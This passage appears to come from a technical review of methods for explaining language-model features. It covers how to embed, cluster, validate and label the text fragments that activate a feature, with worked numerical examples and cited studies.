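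On *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for measures of text similarity, sentence encoders did best at clustering and at matching human preferences, but word overlap did best in a category called information sensitivity, scoring 0.905 against the top encoder's 0.794. For feature explanation, it takes little work to compute both measures and look at the fragments on which they disagree.

### Phrases and scattered words

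Encoders learn mostly from questions, sentences and passages, but a fragment may be two words long or a set of words that stood far apart in the original text. The researcher can embed a fragment in three ways.

The simplest method is to pass the fragment to the encoder alone. This works reasonably well for "money back", which has a clear meaning by itself. But if an activation threshold reduces every fragment to "back", they all get the same vector and clustering can't separate them. A scattered subset such as {mango, pineapple, incredible} also has to be turned into a string, and the order of the words can change its embedding.

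The evidence on such strings comes from general language models, which are not trained as sentence encoders. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that shuffling a text in blocks of eight words left its averaged BERT vector at a cosine of 0.890 with the original, while shuffling every word lowered it to 0.724. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well the similarities among sentences in one model match those in another. Agreement fell from 0.47 to only 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when it received scrambled sentences and 0.21 when it received lists of words. If sentence encoders behave the same way, distances among word lists will be a poor guide to distances among the sentences they came from.

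Another option is to run the whole sentence through the encoder and pool only the chosen tokens. The embedding is $\sum_i w_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, but the researcher can instead set the weights to zero outside the fragment or make them proportional to the feature's activation. The vector for "back" then still reflects "money", while "airline", "flight" and "Lisbon" no longer take up most of the average.

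Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, tested a related form of weighting. They asked a language model a question about a text, recorded how much attention it gave each word before answering, and used those amounts as weights in a separate encoder. One of their datasets consists of sentences of about 30 words, each with one marked name whose type (such as person or place) the embedding should reveal. Ordinary pooling dilutes the name, and moving the weight onto it raised the accuracy of a simple classifier, trained to predict the type from the embedding, by 3 to 11 points. The benefit depended on which words received the weight. When they shuffled the weights within a text, at most about a third of the benefit remained on their main tests.

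With pooling in context, the vector for "back" includes some of the sentence's topic, so a weaker version of the "airline problems" cluster can reappear. Many encoders also let later words affect the vectors of earlier ones. If the model being explained processes text from left to right, the researcher should encode only the text up to and including the token.

The third way is to tell the encoder which aspect of the text to represent. Instruction-following encoders are trained on many requests such as "Identify the customer's emotion", placed before the text. Luo and Chatziafratis tested this with customer messages that could match another message in emotion or in intent. A score of 100 means that the instruction had no effect on the embedding, and 200 means that the embedding always reflected the requested aspect. The smallest Qwen3 encoder scored 190 with instructions. An encoder without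 this training processes the instruction as more text, and adding it doesn't help.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *Your Prompt Should Do More*. They instructed encoders to find the answer to a question, then added a paraphrase of each question to the texts being searched. Without the paraphrases, the same small Qwen3 encoder ranked the right answer first for 72.4% of questions. With them, it did so for 1.4%, because it usually returned the paraphrase. Training with paraphrases as wrong answers raised the figure to 47.0%, while the same training without paraphrases made no difference. Some encoders did much better on a translation task, where two of the eight still found over 95% of the right sentences in their best language.

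Myntti and colleagues tested search, in which only the question carries the instruction. In clustering, every fragment can carry the same instruction, so the failure may be milder. But an instruction such as "Group these by the word they share" may still not outweigh a strong similarity in meaning. More basically, the researcher has to name the aspect before knowing what the feature responds to, and a better encoder would not change that.

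### Negation and numbers

Suppose a feature fires on denials of any kind, such as "not refundable", "no pain" and "never arrived". A sentence encoder is likely to place these fragments near text about refunds, health and deliveries. The labels will then describe three separate topics and omit the denial.

Frias found a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and the same instruction with "administer" in place of "withhold". Such figures make encoders look worse than they are, partly because they reflect shared wording. People usually change only a word or two to reverse a sentence's meaning, but many words to paraphrase it. When Frias matched the pairs for shared words, the two best set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. The encoder in the deployed system he was auditing stayed near chance on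 his wider matched tests. His corpus has only ten base sentences for each of two tasks, so the exact percentages could easily change.

The better encoders register negation, but a feature's fragments vary freely in wording and topic, and those differences can obscure it. Training an encoder on negation helps more than choosing a newer one. On a test that requires ranking two documents correctly for both of two contrasting queries, retraining by Truong and colleagues raised MPNet's score from 8.10% to 40.56%. Random ranking would score 25%, so MPNet started well below chance and is still far from reliable.

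A feature for obligation is at similar risk. In one of Frias's sets, changing "must" to "should" always moved the deployed encoder's vector less than any faithful rewording did, though there were only five rewordings.

Encoders represent numbers less accurately. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The encoders placed the right answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and older ones 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit integers.

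A feature that fires only on large sums of money would therefore probably get the label "prices". One that fires on years before 1900 would get "dates", since years are four-digit integers. Shin and Kim's unit for "21" is compatible with this, because a vector can record which number occurs without making its size easy to compare. The larger encoders do better on some formats. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder reached 71% when the text spelled out "percentage" after a single digit, but only 52% on four-digit integers.

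### Word order and syntax

Some features depend on how words fit together. One might fire on the person an action is done to, and so respond to "Smith" in "Jones sued Smith" and to "Jones" in "Smith sued Jones". If the encoder gives the two sentences nearly the same vector, they will end up in one cluster labeled "lawsuits", and nothing in the cluster will show that the feature depends on the person's role.

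The closest measurement comes from encoders that match text to sound. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) compares descriptions that mention the same sounds but negate a different one, as in "a dog but no siren" and "a siren but no dog". In the text vectors of one model, WAVE-7B, such pairs had a similarity of 0.90, about the same as the 0.91 for a version that preserves the concepts without their arrangement. In CLAP, another such model, swapping which sound was negated changed the vector less than replacing the sounds did. Text-only encoders may do better, and the shuffling results above show that word order affects a pooled vector. But the clustering would need those changes to correspond to grammatical roles, and they may not.

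Luo and Chatziafratis tested grouping by topic, place, emotion, intent, and type of entity, relation or event, but not by sentence structure. Their results therefore give little assurance that instructing an encoder to group fragments by structure would work. For a feature that might depend on syntax, sorting the fragments with a parser is a more direct check.

### Length, topic and function

Selection methods can return a two-word phrase from one text and a forty-word excerpt from another. An encoder may place their vectors far apart even when they express the same concept, and a feature with one meaning will then look polysemantic.

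In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) used a language model to reword, shorten, expand or translate the texts in existing tests. Human raters judged that the changes largely preserved the meaning, but scores on the English datasets fell by an average of 8.4 points, or 4.56 without the translations. Changes in length lowered the scores of every encoder except one built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger encoders scored higher overall, but in the three model families they compared by size, the gap between scores on original and altered texts mostly stayed at around five points.

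These tests cover whole tasks, so they don't show how often a short and a long fragment end up in different clusters. The researcher can avoid much of the problem by cutting all fragments to a similar length, or check for it by comparing the average fragment length in each cluster.

A subtler error is that encoders without instructions tend to group fragments by subject, even when the feature responds to something else. For example, the feature that Wang and colleagues found, which fires on "wait" both inside and outside reasoning, would yield fragments about algebra, travel and cooking. Features for apologies, quotations or a formal tone would also yield fragments on many subjects. Labels based on these groups describe what the texts are about and miss what the word or phrase is doing in them.

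Instruction-following encoders help most here. Luo and Chatziafratis clustered 2,144 news articles once by topic and once by country, and scored how well the clusters matched the known categories. The small Qwen3 encoder scored 55.9 out of 100 without instructions and 68.4 with them. With Luo and Chatziafratis's own weighting method, several ordinary encoders scored between 66 and 69.

The ordinary embeddings already contained the missing aspect, since a simple classifier could predict the country from them with 94% to 96% accuracy. Reweighting the words barely changed that accuracy but raised the match between clusters and countries by 15 to 27 points. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) build on the same observation in *Don't Reinvent the Wheel*. They have a language model label about 3,000 texts for the chosen aspect, then train a small linear transformation that brings texts with the same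 label together. The original embeddings don't change, so a researcher can try another aspect without encoding the corpus again.

When a feature has no known meaning, the researcher can embed the same fragments separately for topic, for tone and for the function of the highlighted word, then compare the clusters. Each set of clusters may look orderly, because texts differ in all of these ways, so the researcher can only decide between them by testing on new text.

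## Clustering the fragments, and telling clusters from noise

The encoder produces one vector per fragment, and a clustering algorithm divides these vectors into groups. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder gives the six "back" fragments these invented vectors:

| Fragment | Vector |
|---|---|
| money back | (0.9, 0.1) |
| cash back | (1.0, 0.0) |
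| lower back | (0.0, 0.9) |
| sore back | (0.1, 1.0) |
| back in 1990 | (-0.9, -0.1) |
| back in March | (-1.0, 0.0) |

All the common algorithms can find the three pairs, but the clusters each one produces depend on settings that the researcher must choose.

### K-means

K-means needs the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It looks for the $k$ centres that minimise the within-cluster sum of squares:

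$$\mathrm{SSE}=\sum_{x}\min_{c}\lVert x-c\rVert^2$$

This is the squared distance from each vector $x$ to its nearest centre $c$, summed over all vectors. The standard algorithm starts with $k$ guessed centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the assigning and moving until nothing changes.

The mean of "money back" and "cash back" is (0.95, 0.05). Each phrase has a squared distance of 0.005 from this mean, so the pair contributes 0.01 to the sum, and the three pairs together contribute 0.03. With only two clusters, the best solution puts refunds and body parts in the same cluster, and the sum rises to 1.65.

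The algorithm can also stop before reaching the lowest possible sum. If the starting centres are "money back", "cash back" and "lower back", the first two fragments each end up alone in a cluster and the other four share the third. No vector is then closer to a different centre, so the algorithm stops with a sum of 2.02. The usual remedy is to run it from several sets of starting centres and keep the clustering with the lowest sum.

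K-means uses straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2-2\cos$, so both measures rank pairs in the same order. Researchers who want to cluster by cosine can rescale the embeddings to length 1 first.

Every fragment must go into some cluster, even if it resembles nothing else. Suppose we add "full back", from a rugby report, at (0, -1). With three clusters, the grouping with the lowest sum (1.23) puts "full back" with the two dates. That cluster's label then has to cover "back in 1990", "back in March" and "full back".

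K-means works best when clusters are round and about equally wide. Schubert (2022) warns in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that k-means can fail when a narrow cluster lies close to a wide one. Fragments could easily form such clusters, for example if a feature responds both to a fixed phrase and to a loose range of related topics.

### Agglomerative clustering with Ward's criterion

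Agglomerative clustering starts with every fragment in its own cluster and merges two clusters at a time. Ward's criterion selects the merger that raises the within-cluster sum of squares least. For clusters of $a$ and $b$ fragments with centres $c_a$ and $c_b$, the increase is

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\lVert c_a-c_b\rVert^2$$

In the example, the first three mergers form the pairs and add 0.01 each. The fourth joins refunds to body parts and adds 1.62, and the last adds 3.21. The mergers form a tree, which the researcher can cut at any level to get any number of clusters. The jump from 0.01 to 1.62 suggests cutting it into three clusters.

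The algorithm has no random start, so the same vectors always give the same tree, apart from ties. But it never undoes a merge, and it has no category for outliers. With three clusters, "full back" joins the dates here too.

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2023), in *Scaled-up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, compared k-means and Ward's method on word vectors from BERT. They grouped the same 245,000 vectors into 600 clusters with each method, then counted the clusters in which at least 95% of the words had the same part of speech. These made up 60.2% of the k-means clusters and 47.8% of the Ward's method clusters, partly, they suggest, because Ward's method produced more very small clusters. Ward's method also needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so with 500 GB of memory it could handle only about a quarter as many words as k-means. A few hundred fragments from one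 feature fit easily in memory with either method.

### DBSCAN and HDBSCAN

DBSCAN, which Carter and colleagues used on the beer reviews, finds dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The researcher sets a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least that many points, including itself, lie within the radius of it. Core points within the radius of one another share a cluster, and other points within the radius of a core point join its cluster. All remaining points are noise.

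With a radius of 0.2 and a minimum of two points, DBSCAN finds the three pairs and leaves "full back" as noise. Raising the minimum to three makes all seven fragments noise. With a minimum of two and a radius of 1.25, refunds and body parts merge, because "money back" is 1.20 from both "lower back" and "sore back". DBSCAN therefore requires choosing a radius instead of $k$, which is no easier because typical distances differ between encoders.

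HDBSCAN clusters the fragments at all radii and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of them, so it can find both tight and loose clusters in the same data. Its main setting is the minimum cluster size. This matters when a feature has only fifty fragments, because a minimum of ten would label all the fragments of an eight-fragment concept as noise.

The noise category keeps stray fragments out of the clusters, but a researcher should report how many fragments it contains. Three neat clusters mean much less if they hold only 30 of 200 fragments. The noise may contain rare concepts, or examples of a pattern such as negation that the encoder scattered across many topics.

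### How many clusters?

The within-cluster sum of squares can't choose $k$ by itself, because it falls with every added cluster and reaches zero when each fragment has its own. A common approach is to plot it against $k$ and look for an "elbow", the point where the curve flattens. The variance ratio criterion replaces this visual judgement with a number. For $n$ fragments, it is

$$\frac{(\mathrm{SSE}_1-\mathrm{SSE}_k)/(k-1)}{\mathrm{SSE}_k/(n-k)}$$

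This compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them, and makes an allowance for the number of clusters. The silhouette score is another option; it compares each fragment's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. For the six "back" fragments, the results are:

| Clusters | Sum of squares | Variance ratio | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | undefined | undefined |
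| 2 | 1.65 | 7.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 241 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 161 | 0.59 |

All the measures point to three clusters, but the feature fires on "back" in all three. The shared word can't affect the scores, because a third entry recording "back" would be 1 in all six vectors and leave every distance unchanged.

The result is rarely this clear with real data. Schubert found that elbow plots looked much alike for three separate groups, for points spread evenly over an area and for a single bell-shaped cloud. The silhouette score was highest with four clusters for the evenly spread points and with three for the cloud. It can't be used to identify a single cluster, because it needs a neighbouring cluster for comparison.

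Schubert recommends the variance ratio, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), or the gap statistic. BIC penalises each added centre, and the gap statistic compares the sum of squares with that from clustering random data. These methods can also fail. A corrected version of BIC gave one cluster for both unclustered datasets, but the variance ratio gave at least nine for the evenly spread points, although its low values indicated that the clusters weren't real. The gap statistic also failed to show that these points were unclustered.

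Sometimes several numbers of clusters are reasonable. In a dataset that Schubert generated from 25 groups, the largest improvement came at eight clusters and the last improvement at 25, while the silhouette method gave 21 because some groups touched. Similarly, "refunds" could be one concept or could divide into cash refunds, store credit and cancelled flights. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on how detailed a description the researcher wants, and it isn't a count of the feature's meanings.

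Some systems use the same number of clusters for every feature. PRISM, for example, uses five. A feature that responds only to refunds then gets five clusters, and perhaps five labels for minor variations in wording. A feature with eight unrelated meanings also gets five, so at least one cluster has to mix two or more of them. Excess labels are easier to fix than mixed clusters, because a reader can notice that "refunds" and "money returned" mean nearly the same thing. A mixed cluster may get a vague label, or one that fits only most of its fragments.

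Hawasly and colleagues also fixed the number of clusters, using 600 for each layer of the model. Earlier work had found 600 to 1,000 clusters to be a good compromise, while the elbow and silhouette methods had given inconsistent results.

### Clusters in data that has none

K-means always returns $k$ clusters because it has no step that could reject the division. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle and reduces the sum of squares by 75%. With three clusters, the reduction is 89%. Yet the line has no gaps, and the points on either side of a cut are as close together as any other neighbours.

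The silhouette doesn't reliably expose this. For fragment $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other fragments in its cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the silhouette of the whole clustering is the average over all fragments. It runs from -1 to 1, and values near zero mean that clusters are barely separate. "Money back" is 0.14 from "cash back" and 1.20 on average from the two body fragments, so it scores 0.88. But the evenly filled line, cut in half, scores 0.63, slightly more than the "back" fragments do with two clusters. A silhouette therefore needs a comparison with data of a similar kind before anyone can call it high.

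Statisticians have developed formal comparisons, and *Consistency of Lloyd's Algorithm Under Perturbations* (2023) describes one called SigClust, which tests a division into two clusters. SigClust estimates how the data spreads in each direction and simulates new data with that spread from a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud. It then runs k-means on the simulated data and checks whether the real clusters are tighter than the simulated ones. This k-means step is essential. As Schubert explains, an ordinary test for a difference between group means would be invalid because k-means has already chosen the groups to make their means differ.

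A significant result only rules out the single Gaussian, which *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) stresses is a weaker conclusion than that the population has clusters. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, relax the Gaussian assumption by simulating from a distribution that has one peak but need not be Gaussian. Even so, *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) points out that a significant test doesn't validate every cluster found.

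For text fragments, all these comparisons are too easy to pass. Any varied corpus contains topics, so even randomly chosen fragments will form clusters. The researcher needs to know whether the feature's fragments cluster differently from random ones.

### Comparison with random fragments

To check whether a feature's clusters are more than noise, the researcher draws a random set of fragments from the same corpus, matching the feature's fragments in number and in mix of lengths and sources, then embeds and clusters them with the same settings. After repeating this a few hundred times, the researcher compares the feature's silhouette score with the scores of the random sets. If the feature scores 0.21 and 40% of the random sets score at least as high, the clusters provide no evidence about the feature.

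Fragments that share a single meaning can have a lower silhouette than random fragments. If a feature responds only to refunds, its fragments should be close together and hard to divide, while random fragments cover many topics and divide easily. Comparing the average similarity between fragments helps identify such cases. High similarity with a low silhouette suggests a single meaning, though the encoder may miss some differences.

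Most random fragments don't contain "back", so they are a poor comparison for the invented feature. A random sample of places where "back" occurs is better. If the feature fires on every "back", its fragments will form the same clusters as this sample, in about the same proportions. If it ignores sentences like "she came back late", the sample will contain a cluster that the feature's fragments lack. This comparison can therefore distinguish two features that the original six fragments could not. It works only if the researcher has noticed the shared word, so it makes sense to count the words common to all clusters before naming any of them.

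### Agreement between runs, samples and encoders

Another check is to repeat the clustering with a different random start, or on a random 80% of the fragments, and see whether the same groups come back. The adjusted Rand index measures this by looking at pairs of fragments. Let $A$ and $B$ be the numbers of pairs that each clustering puts together, $T$ the number that both put together, and $N$ the number of all pairs. The index is

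$$\frac{T-AB/N}{(A+B)/2-AB/N}$$

The term $AB/N$ is the agreement expected by chance, so the index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

The poor k-means result above put "money back" and "cash back" each in its own cluster and the other four fragments together. The correct clustering puts three pairs of fragments together, the poor one puts six pairs together, and two pairs are together in both. With 15 possible pairs, the number expected by chance to be together in both is 3 × 6/15, or 1.2. The adjusted Rand index uses the average of 3 and 6, or 4.5, as the maximum, so its value is (2 − 1.2)/(4.5 − 1.2), or 0.24.

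Low agreement between runs is a strong reason to distrust the clusters, but high agreement is much weaker evidence for them. When points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with two clusters splits them near the middle in every run. With three clusters, it would find the same three pairs of "back" fragments each time, provided that every run keeps the best result from enough starting points.

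Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) show in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* how much clustering results can depend on the similarity measure. They clustered 2,048 SAE features of GPT-2 small rather than the fragments of one feature, but the same lesson applies to fragments. They compared features by which tokens occur together near each feature's strong activations. They judged clusters by purity, the share of features whose type, such as mostly letters or mostly punctuation, matches the most common type in their cluster.

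Over ten random starts, purity stayed at 0.757 with a standard deviation of 0.002, but this stability did not show how much the clusters depended on the way features were compared. Comparing features by the directions in which they write into the model produced clusters that matched the original ones hardly better than chance, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.002. Comparing them by counts of top tokens gave an index of 0.208.

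Purity also failed to show the change, since the direction-based clusters scored 0.754. Symbols such as punctuation were the most common feature type in every one of those clusters, so 0.754 is probably just their share of the whole set. Stable purity is therefore weak evidence that the clusters themselves are stable, and the adjusted Rand index is a better choice.

The equivalent check for fragments is to embed them with a second encoder and compare the clusterings. The second encoder should be quite different from the first, since two encoders trained on similar pairs of texts will probably both divide fragments containing "back" into refunds, body parts and dates. Comparing against clusters based on word overlap would be more informative, because word overlap doesn't depend on what an encoder learned about meaning.

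### What UMAP can create or hide

Many researchers shorten the embeddings before clustering them. UMAP finds each vector's nearest neighbours, then arranges the points in two to ten dimensions by pulling neighbours together and pushing points apart. The older method t-SNE works similarly but pulls neighbours together less strongly.

Reducing the embeddings to fewer dimensions before clustering helps because density-based algorithms struggle with long vectors, where the points are too sparse to form dense regions. UMAP's documentation demonstrates this on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With the images reduced to 50 dimensions, HDBSCAN put only 17% of them into clusters, though almost all of these were right. After UMAP had reduced the images to two dimensions, HDBSCAN clustered over 99% of them, and the adjusted Rand index with the true digits was 0.92. K-means on the original images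 reached 0.37.

This is a real improvement, and it could be verified because the images belong to ten known classes. The true classes of a feature's fragments are unknown, so clusters of fragments can't be checked in the same way. The same documentation warns that UMAP doesn't fully preserve density and can produce "false tears", which split one cluster into several. It also advises against considering only a few neighbours, because the clusters may then reflect noise.

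Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot can't show how strong the clusters are. To place the points, t-SNE converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between two vectors into the weight

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{m\ne i} e^{-d_{im}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the weights don't change. If we add 100 to all squared distances between the "back" fragments, the silhouette of the three pairs drops from 0.89 to about 0.01, but t-SNE has exactly the same possible plots as before.

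Such a change is plausible, because it happens when every fragment has a lot of content that no other fragment shares. The clusters in the plot would then be real but very faint. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant may usefully filter out noise.

UMAP doesn't have this property exactly, but its plot of a dataset of cells still looked much the same after the clusters in the data were made extremely weak. When all points were about equally far apart, changing the squared distances by around 1% made both methods produce completely different pictures.

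Dimensionality reduction can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues embedded 2,225 BBC news articles with a language model and added 1,100 artificial points far from the rest. In the t-SNE plot, the added points no longer stood apart, and the five news topics still looked intact. If UMAP hides stray fragments in the same way, HDBSCAN will no longer mark them as noise, and they will influence the labels.

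Text that falls between two concepts may also appear inside one concept's cluster instead of between the two. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) gives an example from genetics, in which a person with parents from different continents can appear inside one population's cluster. Similarly, a fragment about a refund for back treatment could end up deep inside "refunds". The review advises against clustering on two-dimensional plots, and describes clustering in five to ten dimensions as promising but in need of more validation.

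Biologists disagree about how serious these distortions are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing data to two dimensions distorts it so much that the plots hinder exploration. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that the plots lose distances but can still preserve neighbours and known classes. For fragments, the two positions are largely compatible. A plot can suggest which fragments to read together, but the gaps between its clusters are not evidence of separate concepts.

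Maps like this are already used to interpret language models. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model write explanations for 36,864 SAE features, then embedded the explanations and arranged them with a method based on UMAP. They found groups for punctuation and programming symbols, and treated points far from any group as candidates for rare concepts. This is a convenient way to browse thousands of features, but they report no comparison with chance, and a rare concept could just as well be hidden inside a large group.

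A silhouette calculated after the reduction measures only the reduced points. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) notes that it can show that one projection looks better than another, but not whether a pattern is an artefact. UMAP can also give different results in repeated runs with the same settings. A researcher who clusters after UMAP should compare several runs, calculate the silhouette on the original embeddings, and put the random fragments through the same reduction. If the random fragments form equally clear clusters, the clusters come from the corpus or from UMAP.

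## Naming the clusters

A clustering algorithm groups the fragments, but someone still has to label each cluster by deciding what its fragments have in common. Labeling mistakes are easy to miss because most readers see only the label. The label can be a fragment from the cluster, a few of its distinctive words, an entry from a ready-made list of concepts, or a phrase written by a language model.

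### Labels made from the cluster's own words

The quickest method is to label each cluster with the fragment whose vector lies closest to the cluster's mean. The label is then real text from the corpus, but readers can't tell from a single fragment which of its properties matters. "Money back" could stand for refunds, money in general, or phrases that end in "back". In the invented example, the choice is also arbitrary, since "money back" and "cash back" are equally far from their mean.

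Class-based TF-IDF picks words instead. It treats each cluster as one long document and looks for words that are frequent there but rare in the other clusters. A common version of the score for word $t$ in cluster $c$ is

$$W_{t,c}=f_{t,c}\,\ln\left(1+\frac{A}{f_t}\right)$$

Here $f_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $f_t$ is the number of times it occurs across all clusters, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. The three "back" clusters contain 4, 4 and 6 words, so $A$ is 4.67.

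| Word | Times in the cluster | Times in all clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "money" (refunds) | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| "lower" (body) | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| "in" (dates) | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |
| "1990" (dates) | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |
| "back" (each cluster) | 2 | 6 | 1.15 |

The labels would be "money, cash", "lower, sore" and "in, 1990, March". The feature responds to only one word, and that word ranks last in every cluster because the formula lowers the scores of words that the clusters share.

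Larger clusters can reverse this. Suppose each cluster has fifty two-word fragments, and no word except "back" occurs more than ten times. "Back" then scores 25.5 and every other word at most 24.0, so "back" heads all three lists, a strong hint about what the feature responds to. A researcher can get the same hint from small clusters by taking $f_t$ and $A$ from random text in the corpus instead of from the feature's own clusters. "Back" should then stand out, because it is far more common in these fragments than elsewhere.

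*Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) calls word lists like these characteristic labels and contrasts them with the descriptive labels that a person or a language model would write. One cluster of physics papers has a characteristic label that begins "Standard model, higgs, lhc", which ChatGPT turned into "Particle physics", although "particle" isn't in the list. Descriptive labels are easier to read but less specific, and they can leave out topics. For example, ChatGPT turned a list that begins with "Lens, microlensing, gravitational lens" and continues with rotation curves and barred galaxies into "Galactic Dynamics", which doesn't cover the lensing. In the paper's evaluation, descriptive labels performed at or near the level of characteristic ones, so the gain is mostly in readability.

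### Labels from a fixed list

A researcher can also match each cluster to concepts that people have already defined. *ConceptX* (Alam, Dalvi and colleagues, 2022) matches clusters to traditional linguistic categories and shows the matches to human annotators as a starting point. A simple rule is to tag every word in a cluster and accept a category if it covers nearly all of them. Hawasly and colleagues required 95% for parts of speech.

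*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a library of over 33,000 concepts from fields such as science, medicine and law, and a trained program that labels any text with them. The project also included a human study to check that the concepts mean something to people and don't merely sound fluent.

Choosing names from a fixed list makes features easier to compare, because "refunds" means the same thing wherever it appears. But the right name may not be on the list. A list of subjects probably has entries close to "refunds" and "back pain", but none for the word "back". A list of parts of speech wouldn't work either, because "back" is an adverb in "money back" and a noun in "lower back". If the procedure always returns the closest entry, the researcher won't know when none fits.

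### What a labelling prompt contains

A language model isn't restricted to a list or to the words in the fragments, but its label depends heavily on what the prompt shows it. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, gave ChatGPT a bare list of words and asked for a short label. Later prompts include more. Compare theirs with the one that Shin and Kim wrote for their SAE of sentence embeddings, and with those in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) and *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026):

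| Prompt | Main evidence | Surrounding text | Can the model decline to give a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousi and colleagues | All words in the cluster | None by default | No |
| Shin and Kim | The 20 sentences with the highest activations, with scores | Whole sentences, no token marked | Yes, with "Unlabelable" |
| Miller and colleagues | Up to 20 passages, active token marked | Ten tokens on either side | Yes, with "No coherent concept." |
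| Specht and colleagues | Up to 20 frequent tokens and ten predicted next tokens | Four passages that end at the token | No |

Two of these prompts, one from Shin and Kim and the other from Miller and colleagues, label a feature from all its sampled texts at once, without clustering them. This is useful even when clusters are available, because a labeller given all six "back" fragments together has a fair chance of noticing the shared word. It is less likely to mention the word if given only "money back" and "cash back".

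The number of examples needed to name a cluster depends on the clusters. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, rebuilt the collections of papers behind 100 published literature analyses, grouped the papers by their references or citations, and had a language model describe the groups. The model did better with the full contents of groups based on shared references, but the ten most central papers were often enough for groups based on direct citations. Fragments are short, so a prompt can usually hold the whole cluster. If it can't, a random sample is safer than the fragments nearest the centre, which make the cluster look more uniform than it is. Mousi and colleagues got more meaningful labels when they repeated each word as often as it occurred instead of listing it once.

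Marking the active token keeps the labeller from being misled by the rest of the sentence, as the encoder was in the Lisbon example. Miller and colleagues put the active token in brackets and require the label to quote it. They also tell the model to complete partial words, so that "umbr" counts as "umbrella". For the invented feature, this prompt should produce the word "back". But the quoting rule is too strict for other features. Under this rule, the model would give the label "full stop" to the earlier feature that fires at the end of sentences about refunds.

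Some prompts include texts from outside the cluster. One prompt in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) lists texts marked IN and nearby texts marked OUT, and the model must find a name that covers the IN texts but not the OUT texts. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) draws negative examples from neighbouring clusters and has the model write inclusion and exclusion criteria.

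For a single feature, telling the labelling model to choose a label that excludes the OUT texts can backfire. If the feature responds to the word "back", OUT texts taken from its other clusters will include "lower back" and "back in 1990". The correct label covers those too, so the instruction rules it out and pushes the model towards "refunds". The OUT texts should come from places where the feature does not activate.

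Finally, the prompt can allow the model to find no pattern. Shin and Kim tell GPT-4o-mini to check for a strong connection before naming anything, and not to force a label if the pattern is weak. They report that it found coherent labels for most of the features they selected, but they don't count the refusals.

Giving a labeller the option to decline may have little effect. Specht and colleagues used a separate prompt to sort clusters into semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. They applied it to 9,398 clusters from a Llama model and 11,496 from a Qwen model, and the three definite categories add up to 99.9% and 100%, respectively. The labeller therefore almost never answered "unclear", unless they dropped the unclear clusters before calculating the percentages.

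### ChatGPT's labels in 2023

Mousi and colleagues ran their study when ChatGPT was new. They clustered the vectors of individual words in BERT's final layer with Ward's method, asking for 600 clusters, and compared ChatGPT's labels with ones that people had written for an earlier study. Three annotators looked at each cluster as a word cloud with sample sentences, and answered three questions. On 269 clusters, the majority answers were:

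| Question | Majority answers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | 244 yes, 25 no | 0.71 |
| If so, is it accurate? | 181 accurate, 60 imprecise | 0.34 |
| How does it compare with the human label? | 82 better, 121 equal, 58 worse | 0.56 |

The headline figure is that 90.7% of the labels were acceptable. But only 181 of the 269, or 67%, were both acceptable and accurate.

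Fleiss' kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of annotators and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

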